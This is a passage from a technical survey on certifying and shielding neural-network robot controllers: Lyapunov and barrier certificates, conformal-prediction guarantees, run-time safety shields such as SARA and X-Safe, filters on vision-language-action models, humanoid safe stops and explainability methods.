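Ledesma Martin and Pauli train the controller and V in three phases. First, they train the controller network to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard formula that is optimal for a linear approximation of the system. Next, they train V for this fixed controller. Finally, they train both together. The loss at each sampled state is how far V's decrease falls short of a chosen margin.

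Random samples miss small regions where the condition fails, so every ten rounds the software runs the same kind of gradient search for violations as α,β-CROWN and adds the states it finds to the training data. Once training ends, an exact solver divides the region into cells and looks for the largest possible increase of V in each. If this maximum is negative in every cell, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the software adds the solver's counterexamples to the training data and resumes training. This cycle is called counterexample-guided training.

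Some network designs leave less to verify. One that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use keeps V between two multiples of the squared distance:

½μ²·|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²·|x|²

V is then positive away from the target for any weights, and only the decrease condition needs checking. The ratio ν/μ limits how stretched the certified region can be. With a ratio of 3, the region's farthest point can be at most three times as far from the target as its nearest edge. With a ratio of 1, V is a multiple of the squared distance, the function that limits SEDS. Engineers using these networks face the same choice between a simple V that is easy to trust and a flexible one that suits more motions.

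Near the target, the required decrease shrinks toward zero and rounding errors matter, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check. Such a proof shows that the robot ends up close to its target, but not that it settles exactly there.

Counterexample-guided training often needs a carefully chosen starting controller, and the result can be hard to verify. According to the tutorial, certified training helps by using the verifier's worst-case bounds as the training loss. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains barrier functions in a similar way, with a loss that covers whole sets of states instead of points. Once the loss reaches zero, the barrier function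 is valid and needs no separate check.

### Verified regions from 2024 to 2026

The largest region in which a controller has been proven stable is often much smaller than the region in which it works. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tried to close this gap with a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that stays below 1 throughout the true region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. During training, the current version of this function shows roughly where the edge is, so the software can sample both sides of it. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain, and training on random samples never succeeded.

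The team verified the results with an extended version of α,β-CROWN:

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | Region of attraction proved | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Region of attraction proved | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that the drone never leaves one set | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated flights reached the target | – |

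Going from two to four variables increased the time about 20,000-fold. The older solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart.

The team compared their method with a 2024 discrete-time method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang. On the cart, the 2024 method succeeded in one run out of five, and its region was 330 times smaller in volume. On the planar drone, the new region was about 150,000 times larger in volume. Volume grows quickly with the number of variables, so in six dimensions this factor means the region extends only about 7 times as far in each direction. The team checked the new drone region only with a gradient search, which found no violations but doesn't prove there are none.

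Simulation alone would have been misleading. When the team trained the cart's controller without the counterexample phase, all simulated runs reached the target, but the Lyapunov function failed verification every time. On the 12-variable drone, the gradient search kept finding violations even after long training, although every simulated flight converged.

Work from 2026 has added disturbances and new benchmarks, mostly on systems of similar size. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, require V to decrease even under the worst disturbance within a known limit. V decreases only until the error is small, as with friction outside the Slotine-Li model, so they can guarantee that the error ends up within a band around zero, but not that it converges to zero. They simulated six systems, including a SCARA arm,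 a common type of assembly robot.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a formal proof with dReal for a three-variable system in which an iron ball is held at a set height. The Lyapunov function V also decreased in many states outside the certified region, so the controller probably works from more states than the proof covers.

The yearly verifier competition now includes a benchmark on the stability of a neural controller for the planar drone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers that support only a limited set of functions can take part. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximating network, not to the drone itself.

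The seven-joint arm at the bench has 14 state variables when its controller commands torques, more than any system in the table. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying a velocity for the hand, as SEDS does, and leaving the torques to a separate controller.

### Neural and polynomial models on the same handwriting

Binny and colleagues use this simplification in S²-NNDS, which uses three networks to learn a motion from demonstrations. The networks represent the velocity f, the Lyapunov function V and the barrier function h. In the sign convention used here, h must be non-negative where the hand may start and negative inside every obstacle, and it must not decrease along the motion within a thin band around h = 0. The software trains all three networks together, tests random states and adds any that violate a condition to the training data, repeating this until it finds no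 more violations.

Their rival was ABC-DS, a 2024 method that uses polynomials for the motion and both certificates and checks them with sums of squares. Both methods learned shapes from the LASA handwriting dataset with obstacles added. The table gives the mean squared error in velocity and a measure of how far the drawn path departs from the demonstrated shape, regardless of timing. Lower is better for both:

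| Shape | Squared error, neural | Squared error, polynomial | Path difference, neural | Path difference, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.132 |
| S | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.234 | 0.336 |
| C | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.288 | 0.381 |
| G | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.737 | 0.862 |
| P | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.667 | 0.950 |
| N | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Worm | 0.026 | no result | 0.071 | no result |
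| Angle | 0.044 | no result | 0.341 | no result |

The neural method followed the shape more closely than ABC-DS in all six cases where both produced a result. Its squared error was lower in four of those cases, but for the N it was four times as high. In the worm and angle tests, some demonstrations ran through the obstacle. The neural method changed the motion to avoid it, while ABC-DS found no solution.

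On four shapes with the obstacles from the original ABC-DS study, the results were closer. The neural method had the lower squared error on two shapes and the smaller path difference on three. Its certified safe area was larger on three of the four.

The comparison probably understates what polynomials can do. Every ABC-DS run reached the 100-iteration limit before the solver converged. The solver was also reliable only with simple sets, so Binny and colleagues replaced many obstacles and starting regions with ellipses for ABC-DS. In one cluttered scene, any workable ellipse overlapped the demonstrations and made the problem unsolvable.

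Binny and colleagues also recorded motions on a Franka arm and learned them with three obstacles around the intended path. A real Franka arm then drew the learned shapes with a pen. An impedance controller managed the pen's height and pressure, so the networks controlled only its two-dimensional position on the paper.

The two methods differ more in their guarantees than in their accuracy. With ABC-DS, the hand provably reaches the target from any starting point, provided the solver finishes. S²-NNDS has a statistical guarantee inside a bounded workspace. Binny and colleagues acknowledge that even within that workspace, the hand is sure to reach the target only from a surrounding region of unknown size.

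### Split conformal prediction

The statistical guarantee comes from split conformal prediction, which turns scores on random samples kept out of training (hence "split") into a statement about the next sample. S²-NNDS measures how badly each sampled state violates each of the five conditions on V and h, and uses the largest violation as the score. A score of zero or less means that the state meets every condition.

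Suppose an engineer draws 99 random states and the worst (highest) score among them is −0.02. A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so its score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. The new state therefore also meets all the conditions with a probability of at least 99%. The coverage formula of Lützow and colleagues uses the same counting argument.

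That figure is an average over all the sets of 99 states the engineer could have drawn, and an unlucky set might miss a larger faulty region. If 2% of the workspace violated a condition, 99 random states would all miss it with a probability of 0.98⁹⁹, or 14%. S²-NNDS therefore uses a stricter requirement, 99% confidence that at least 99% of the workspace meets the conditions. If no sampled state fails, this takes 459 samples, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%.

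The remaining 1% matters because a barrier function works only if its condition holds all along the edge of the safe set. In a workspace of one square metre, 1% is 100 cm². That area could form a ring about 1.5 cm wide around a circular obstacle with a radius of 10 cm. If the condition failed throughout that ring, the hand could enter the obstacle from any direction without contradicting the statistical guarantee.

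Random sampling is also a weak test of this edge. If the band around h = 0 covers 2% of the workspace, only about nine of the 459 samples fall in it. The robot doesn't visit states at random either. If an arm repeats one task and its path crosses a faulty patch, it crosses that patch in every cycle. The theorem from Binny and colleagues limits only the share of faulty states, although they write that "safe navigation is formally guaranteed" from anywhere in the safe region.

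A proof for all states leaves no such gap. Such a proof may well have been feasible for the handwriting tests, which have only two state variables, since α,β-CROWN needed less than four seconds for other systems of that size. Conformal prediction has an advantage for larger systems because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 459 samples are enough to make the same statement about a system with 14 variables. But that statement concerns 99% of a 14-dimensional volume, and the arm will never visit most of that volume.

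### Certified properties that protect a person

Stability guarantees that the hand reaches its target, but not that it takes a reasonable route. When the Katana arm started to the left of its container, it at first went around the container and approached from the right, because no demonstration had covered the left side. This motion met every condition in the SEDS theorem, but a worker standing on the right would not have expected it. More demonstrations corrected the route without changing the guarantee.

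The certificates above for hand velocities also do not limit speed. If an engineer multiplies f by ten, every SEDS constraint still holds and V still decreases. The barrier condition in S²-NNDS also holds, because it restricts only the direction of motion at the edge of the safe set. A hand certified at 0.25 m/s would remain certified at 2.5 m/s, about three times the limit for brief contact between a 4 kg robot and a trapped forearm.

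A Lyapunov function gives some protection by confining the hand. Under SEDS, if the arm follows its commands, a hand that starts 22.4 cm from its target never gets farther from it, so it can't reach a worker who stays outside that radius. With V = x² + 9y² and the same start, V never exceeds 1,300, so the hand could move up to 36 cm from the target. The flexibility that let the hand get around the fixture also enlarges the area the worker has to avoid.

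To protect a person directly, engineers have to build the injury requirement into the safe set. For power and force limiting, they can use

h = 1.28 − ½·M·v²

where 1.28 joules is the energy at which a trapped forearm reaches its 320-newton limit in ISO's collision model, M is the reflected mass and v the hand's speed. Keeping h non-negative limits a 4 kg robot to 0.8 m/s wherever the worker stands, so the certificate needs no model of the worker's movements. It does need an upper limit on the mass of the box.

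For speed and separation monitoring, h has to include the worker. Let d be the gap between hand and worker, v the speed at which the hand approaches, a its braking rate and w the worker's top speed:

h = d − v²/(2a) − w·v/a

While the arm brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most v + w. The sum of the two subtracted terms shrinks at exactly v + w, so h can't fall. An arm that starts braking while h is non-negative will therefore stop before contact, although the worker can still walk into it once it has stopped. The subtracted terms equal the separation distance S from the section on injury limits, except that they leave out the reaction delay, which engineers have to add.

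This barrier function depends only on the gap and the speed, so it is far easier to verify than one for the full state of the arm. But it treats the robot's hand and the worker as points on a line. The S²-NNDS certificate makes a similar simplification by covering only the hand's position and fixed obstacles. Neither covers the elbow, which can hit a worker while the hand is still far away.

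## Checking a neural network's commands at run time with an analytic model

Certificates for a whole arm are hard to find, and networks that steer from camera images are too large for today's verifiers. A safety shield avoids both problems by checking each command just before the robot carries it out. The check uses an analytic model of the arm and a bound on how people move, so it doesn't require a proof about the network that produced the command.

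### One cycle of SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues, whose condition for safe contact opened the section on injury limits, built a shield called SARA (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis). On their real robot it ran 167 times a second. A network or any other planner proposes a goal, and software turns the goal into a planned motion. Each cycle then has five steps:

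1. The shield takes the next few milliseconds of the planned motion and appends a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It computes the space that each robot link could occupy during this combined motion, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time at up to 1.6 m/s. Both include allowances for measurement error and delay.
3. Where the two spaces overlap, contact is possible, and the shield determines whether the robot could trap the body part or only push it away.
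4. It compares the link's kinetic energy at that moment with a limit for the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool.
5. If every check passes, the robot carries out the next few milliseconds of the planned motion. If any check fails, it follows the braking manoeuvre from the last cycle that passed.

Suppose the arm's hand moves at 1 m/s toward the worker's hand, 30 cm away. The arm brakes at 5 m/s² and has an effective mass of 4 kg. Ignoring sensor delay, it stops in 0.2 seconds. In that time the robot covers 10 cm and the worker's hand up to 32 cm, so they could touch. The earliest they could touch is after 0.13 seconds, when the robot has slowed to 0.34 m/s and has 0.23 joules of kinetic energy. The limit for blunt contact with a hand is 0.49 joules, so the motion passes. If the robot held a tool with an edge, the same motion would pass in open space, where the worker's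 hand can move away and the limit is 0.375 joules. It would fail just above the bench, where the robot could trap the hand and the limit is 0.02 joules.

The shield treats trapping as possible unless the body part can't reach the bench, the gap between link and bench stays wider than the body part, or every point on the link is moving away from the bench. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because one end of a link can rise while the other comes down. If two body parts might touch, such as one hand resting on the other, the shield also treats them as a single thicker part with the stricter of their limits.

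### Why the guarantee has no time limit

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. It may take a step only if the shield has verified both the step and a braking manoeuvre that follows it. During the step, the shield checks the next one. If that check passes, the robot has a new verified manoeuvre to fall back on. If it fails, the robot follows the old manoeuvre to a standstill, and the same reasoning applies from there. The old manoeuvre is still valid even though the person has moved, because its check covered everywhere the person could have gone.

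This argument does not depend on what the network proposes. If it proposed a dangerous motion in every cycle, the robot would stay at rest or keep braking. As with the safety filter on the UR5, the robot is not guaranteed to finish the task.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the shield from arms to other robots. The shield requires a state that the robot can reach from any other state and in which it remains safe indefinitely, such as a full stop for an arm.

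SARA shield's guarantee covers the first impact but not the sustained squeeze if the robot stops while pinning someone. To address the squeeze, Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor and a reaction that starts within 100 milliseconds. They also assume that people don't actively move into a harmful contact, so only the robot's speed counts toward the contact energy.

### How much work a shielded robot gets done

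To compare safety methods, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. This gave 30 trials. The robot stood still during the recordings. In simulation, it then moved between two pick-and-place positions among the recorded people. The table shows how far it got along its path with a blunt tool, as a share of what it would have covered with no safety measures:

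| Method | Progress | Proven safe under the team's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by reflected mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
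| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The robot followed a set path, so these trials tested the shield without a neural network working under it. The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot. With a real robot and a person working beside it, progress was similar to that in these trials, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping before contact.

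Distinguishing trapping from free contact raised progress from 82.3% to 92.6% even with a blunt tool, although the team's energy limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases. The rule for touching body parts may explain the gain, because the stricter combined limit applies only when the shield can't rule out trapping.

To test contact with trapped body parts, the team drove the robot into a force gauge with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, repeating each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The team entered the body part's position manually, so the tests show that the robot limits its energy when the shield has the correct position, but not that the system would find a trapped hand by itself.

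For free contact, the robot struck a pendulum, and the team calculated the energy from the height of the pendulum's swing. The result stayed below the limit at every setting. But the pendulum can't receive more energy than the robot had, so the robot may have had more than was measured. The paper concludes the reverse, that the robot's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's. If both have the same mass, a perfect bounce transfers all the robot's energy, while a collision without any bounce transfers only a quarter. At higher speeds the measured energy fell well below the limit, which the team takes as a possible sign that the bounce was imperfect.

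### Shielding a policy while it learns

An earlier version of the shield, which stops the robot before any contact, did run with a neural network. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a policy for a simulated six-joint arm at a table where a person was working. The policy chose a new intermediate goal five times a second, while the shield checked the motion 250 times a second, so the shield could react to the person well before the policy's next decision.

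In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random goals. About 20% of episodes without the shield included a collision while the robot was moving, compared with none with the shield. Both policies ended training with a success rate of about 65%, so the shield hardly reduced performance in this test. In another 10% of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the stationary robot, which is safe under the standard's definition. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

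In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the shield probably helped by letting the policy explore for longer. These results come from a single recording of one person's movements, shifted slightly in position and time.

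### X-Safe and its statistical guarantee

Stopping often leaves a robot stuck beside an obstacle. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a different fallback. Its guarantee is only statistical, but in exchange the method transfers easily between arms. The software samples 1,024 sets of joint angles close to the current ones and tests each for collisions in a simulator. It uses the collisions to cut unsafe parts off the region around the current angles, and repeats this until few samples collide.

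X-Safe then shortens the policy's movement without changing its direction. Suppose the largest permitted movement in that direction is 0.015 rad but the safe region extends only 0.010 rad. X-Safe scales every movement in that direction to two thirds of its length, even one of 0.006 rad that was already inside the region. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle. If the software can't establish a safe region in time, it falls back to moving the arm toward the middle of the best region found so far.

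In 200 simulated episodes, a Franka arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin:

| Controller | Task success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| With RAIL, an earlier safeguard | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.02%. When the team replaced the fallback with a simple stop, success fell from 66% to 44%. On a second, real arm with an obstacle in its way, the policy alone hit something in all 25 runs and succeeded in 52%. With X-Safe it hit nothing and succeeded in 44%, but successful runs took almost twice as long.

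These results are better than the guarantee behind them, which is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the region's volume is unsafe. As with conformal prediction, the arm's own path could still cross the unsafe part. The confidence also drops by half a percentage point with every action, so it reaches zero after 200 actions, and the simulated episodes averaged more than 1,000 actions. The theorem's formula also requires about 2,120 samples at the published settings, twice as many as the experiments used.

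X-Safe assumes that obstacles stay still during each check. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people to future work.

### The smallest change that satisfies one inequality

A barrier-function filter doesn't plan a braking manoeuvre. It looks for the command u closest to the network's command that still meets the barrier condition:

minimise |u − u_network|² subject to (rate of change of h) ≥ −α·h

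If u is the hand's velocity and h is its distance from an obstacle, the condition limits only the speed of approach. With α = 10 per second and h = 2 cm, the hand may approach at up to 0.2 m/s. If the network commands 0.5 m/s toward the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The filter doesn't change commands that already meet the condition.

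*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares this approach with a switching filter, which replaces the whole command when danger is near. A robot arm had to move an open bag without spilling its contents. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled them. With the switching filter, it lifted the bag the least but could move it only a little along the table. The barrier filter removed only the unsafe parts of each command, so the arm could slide the bag along the table. Because spilling is hard to describe with equations, the barrier function was learned, and the experiment measured the filter's performance without proving that it is safe.

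A filter that makes the smallest change to the network's command can also leave the robot stuck. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, note that a conflict between controller and barrier can create unwanted resting points. If an obstacle lies exactly between the hand and its target, the filter keeps removing the forward motion that the network commands, and there is no sideways motion to take the hand around the obstacle.

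The arm must also be physically able to meet the condition. With α = 10, a hand approaching at the highest permitted speed v has to brake at 10·v, which is 10 m/s² at 1 m/s. An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² can do this only below 0.5 m/s. Engineers can avoid the problem by including the braking distance in h, as in the barrier function for a moving worker in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single barrier function often doesn't stay valid when contact begins or changes.

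### Filters on vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to put a barrier filter on such a model. A second network uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits one ellipsoid around these points and another around the gripper, and h measures the separation between them. The filter itself takes 0.36 milliseconds per step.

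Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended this design to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and used the camera image to track an obstacle as it moved. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a filter of the AEGIS type on a real Franka arm with an obstacle on the direct path. All three studies used versions of the same model, π0.5:

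| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated, still obstacles | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |
| Agarwal, simulated, mostly moving obstacles | 66% | 27% | 63% | 61% |
| Agarwal, small real arm, 16 runs each | 11 runs | 3 runs | 13 runs | 11 runs |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, sponge into basket, 20 runs each | 100% | 0% | 30% | 5% |

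The filter greatly reduced collisions every time, but its effect on task success varied. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, it raised success because the unfiltered robot often knocked obstacles into its own path. In the sponge task, the filter pushed the arm into positions missing from the training data, and the policy could not recover. A different model, GR00T N1.5, did better on the same task, succeeding in 35% of runs without the filter and 40% with it.

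Huang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by changing the training data. Replacing 150 similar demonstrations with 150 that reached the goal along varied paths raised π0.5's success on the sponge task with the filter from 5% to 65%. Demonstrations that went around obstacles raised it to 75%. The filter was still necessary, because without it the two retrained policies collided in 20% and 35% of runs, and in 50% and 65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

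None of these tests used a person as the obstacle, although someone carried the obstacle by hand in Agarwal's tests on the real arm. The filters also keep the robot away only from the object the software has selected.

### When the sensors are wrong

Hu and colleagues proved that their gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming that the software has identified the right object and that the ellipsoid completely encloses it. In their tests, 31% of the filtered episodes still included a collision. The software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as outliers before fitting the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid can leave out part of the real object. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to misidentified objects, wrong positions and these discarded points, but also to arm links that the barrier doesn't cover.

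SARA shield likewise assumes a known limit on measurement error and delay. An engineer can allow for a hand that is 3 cm from its measured position by enlarging the person's reachable set by 3 cm. This doesn't help if the sensor misses a person completely, because the shield then has no reachable set to enlarge. Every check passes, and the robot can hit that person at full speed even though the proof contains no mistake.

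The team met its assumption in the laboratory with a motion-tracking system. A factory might use cameras and a neural network that detects people, but then the safety proof depends on that network. Verifying it poses the same problem as verifying a camera-driven policy, so the system still relies on an unverified network, now in the sensor instead of the controller. Agarwal's tests show that such a network can fail systematically. In six of 624 episodes, the naming network produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object. Filters that find the obstacle through the policy's own attention, as in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), also depend on an unverified network.

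Engineers can avoid neural perception by using a light curtain, which detects only that something has crossed a line. Thumm and Althoff note that their SARA shield works with a light curtain but makes the robot move more cautiously. Without the positions of individual body parts, the robot has to assume the worst case, and the shield would lose much of its advantage over a fixed zone.

### When the robot model is wrong

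Better sensing alone would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions in Agarwal's simulations. In the condition with the longest one-way obstacle motion, the full system had collisions in 22.4% of episodes. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and true motion, the rate fell only to 18.4%.

The paper lists the differences between its theory and implementation. The filter predicts the forearm's motion from the hand's command, but the simulated arm's joints can move differently. The barrier condition doesn't include the obstacle's speed, and the elbow has no ellipsoid. If no command meets all the conditions, the software executes the network's original command. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for the complete system.

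SARA shield has stronger protection, because it always keeps a verified manoeuvre in reserve and allows for a bounded tracking error. But its energy check assumes rigid links with known masses. Suppose the robot's hand moves at 0.8 m/s with an effective mass of 4 kg. Its energy is 1.28 joules, just below the shield's 1.3-joule limit for a forearm. If the hand is holding a 2 kg box that the model omits, the true energy is 1.92 joules. The box can also lengthen the braking distance, so the verified manoeuvre might not end where predicted. The shield therefore needs a guaranteed upper limit on the payload, such as the upper end of an interval from set-membership estimation.

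### When stopping isn't safe

An arm bolted to a bench can switch off its motors and apply its brakes without moving from its place, but a humanoid that does this falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill that its controller has to actively maintain.

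A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller that brings it to a stable stance with both feet firmly on the ground. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe-stoppable envelope as the set of states from which a given fallback controller can reach this stance reliably, without a fall or a forbidden collision. A robot in the middle of a fast turn may be outside the envelope, where the fallback controller may fail to keep it upright. The method trains a neural network to recognise which states are inside the envelope.

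*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) also trains the fallback controller. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. The states came from recorded human movements that were not in the training data. A learned estimator decides whether the robot can still stop or should make a controlled fall, and it wrongly classed 3.9% of the unstoppable states as stoppable.

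These are good results for a hard control problem, but the fallback can't replace the braking manoeuvre in the induction, which has to succeed every time. The fallback is a neural network, and another network predicts whether it will work. To prove such a humanoid safe, engineers would have to verify both networks together with the physics of balance, including every contact between the feet and the floor.

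## What can be explained in each kind of controller

Even if engineers verified both networks of such a humanoid, they might not be able to say why it stepped left before it stopped. Whether that matters depends on who is asking. People want explanations of a robot for at least four purposes, and each has its own test:

- To predict behaviour, a person must be able to say what the robot will do in a situation they haven't seen.
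- To find the cause of an accident, an investigator needs a factor whose removal would have changed the movement.
- To repair a fault, an engineer has to know what to change without spoiling the rest of the behaviour.
- To help a co-worker, an explanation must be true, and must arrive early enough to act on.

Billard and colleagues also want explanations so that people can assign responsibility after an accident. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey finding that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

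### Tracing a wrong movement to a wrong payload

Suppose the one-joint arm from the section on adaptive control (K = 20, λ = 5, adaptation switched off) should hold a 3 kg box level, 0.5 m from its axis, but the box settles 4.9 cm too high and bumps a worker's elbow on the way. The controller's log lists each torque term. The gravity term is 24.5 newton-metres upward and the feedback term is 9.8 downward, which leaves the 14.7 required to hold a 3 kg box.

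Only one number in the gravity term could be so far off. Dividing 24.5 by 4.905 shows that the controller assumed a mass of 5 kg. The investigator weighs the box, finds that it is 3 kg, and checks the force sensor that supplied the estimate. The sensor reads 19.6 newtons too high, which is the weight of 2 kg. With the correct mass in the equation, the calculated error disappears.

This explanation identifies the cause and the repair. It also implies that the same sensor fault should raise any box held at that distance by about 4.9 cm, which anyone can test. But it is of little help to the worker, because a display that reads "payload 5 kg" is a warning only to someone who knows that the box weighs 3 kg.

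*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) notes that people have to interpret a neural network's behaviour as a whole because its individual weights have no physical meaning.

### When a parameter stops meaning what its name says

A learned parameter can stop matching the physical quantity it is named after. Suppose a worn bearing adds 4 newton-metres of friction that the model omits. With adaptation on, the mass estimate rises to about 3.8 kg as the arm slowly lifts the 3 kg box. The arm follows its path well, but an engineer who trusts the log will look for a heavier box instead of a worn bearing. The engineer can detect the friction by comparing this estimate with the one on the way down, which is about 2.2 kg.

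Parameters that engineers can identify only in combination cause a different error. Suppose the log records a load of 3 kg at 0.5 m, but the load is really 2 kg at 0.75 m. Measurements taken with the arm at rest can't distinguish the two. The arm will take longer to stop than an investigator would calculate from the log, so the investigator may blame the brakes.

Large optimising controllers are hard to follow even when every parameter is correct. Cardona and colleagues describe two designs for humanoids that compute the whole body's motion by optimisation. One minimises a weighted sum of objectives, such as accuracy, effort and contact force. Suppose a term of weight 8 pulls the hand toward a point 10 cm ahead, and a term of weight 2 pulls it back to a resting posture at zero:

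8(x − 10)² + 2x²

The sum is smallest at x = 8 cm. Suppose the robot's balance limit and the torque limit of an elbow motor each restrict x to at most 6 cm, so the hand stops there. Removing either limit alone changes nothing, so testing one factor at a time would suggest that neither matters. An engineer can find the cause by removing both limits together, but with many terms and limits there are too many combinations to try.

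The other design ranks the tasks strictly, with balance first, which makes it easier to tell which task overrode which. According to Cardona and colleagues, it also makes soft goals such as comfort and speed harder to trade off, and can cause artefacts when the robot switches tasks.

### Attribution maps and how to test them

The most common explanation for a network is an attribution map, which scores each input by how much it influenced the output. For a camera image, this is a heat map over the pixels. Some methods compute the score from the output's slope with respect to each input. Others change or hide part of the input and measure how the output changes.

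These methods can disagree even on a tiny network. The two-unit network from the section on verification commands a speed equal to the distance x up to 1 m, and a constant 1 m/s beyond that. At x = 1.5 m the slope is zero, so a slope-based map would give the distance no importance. A method that replaces x with zero would give it importance, because the command drops from 1 m/s to zero. Both scores are computed correctly, but the first measures the effect of a small change in x, and the second measures what x contributes compared with zero.

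A saliency map also doesn't show how the network uses the parts of the image it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. Likewise, an engineer can't tell from a map that highlights a worker's hand whether the robot is about to avoid the hand or reach for it.

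In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that nobody can check a saliency map against a deep network's real reasons, because nobody knows those reasons. They cite Atrey and colleagues, who altered scenes in Atari games, for example by mirroring the wall in Breakout, and found that popular explanations of game-playing networks often did not hold up. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring a network but not for explaining it. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can compare these maps with a mechanism they know completely, but have so far demonstrated this only qualitatively.

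Researchers can test whether a map is faithful even without ground truth. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) requires that keeping the highly scored inputs preserves the output and that removing them prevents it. A single command is a poor output to test on a robot, because changing it alters every later camera image.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) rerun the whole task to measure how much each input contributes in each phase. They split a successful run into phases and replace one input during one phase, for example by substituting an average image for the wrist camera's view. The simulated robot then continues until the task ends, so the result includes the later effects of the replacement. Each combination of phase and input gets a Shapley value, which is its average contribution over different orders of adding the inputs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of runs with both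 camera and instruction, 60% with the camera alone, 20% with the instruction alone, and 0% with neither. The camera adds 60 percentage points if it is added first and 70 if it is added second, so its value is 65. The instruction adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25.

Kim and Park applied this to a vision-language-action model on 30 simulated tasks. In 25 of them, the most important input changed from one phase to another. Compared with scores based on the immediate command, their scores more faithfully identified the inputs that the task needed. For some pairs of inputs, losing the earlier one made the later one contribute about 3.3 times as much, so an input's importance is not fixed.

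With three phases and four inputs, the method needs over 1,600 runs of one task to cover its 128 random orders. It also requires a successful run to start from, but an accident investigator has a failed one and can't recreate the worker's position.

### Copying a network into a tree or a formula

Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the network. For a decision tree, software records the network's commands in many states and then looks for yes-or-no questions that sort the states into groups with similar commands. A small tree for the two-unit network could be:

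| Distance to target | Tree's command | Network's command |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
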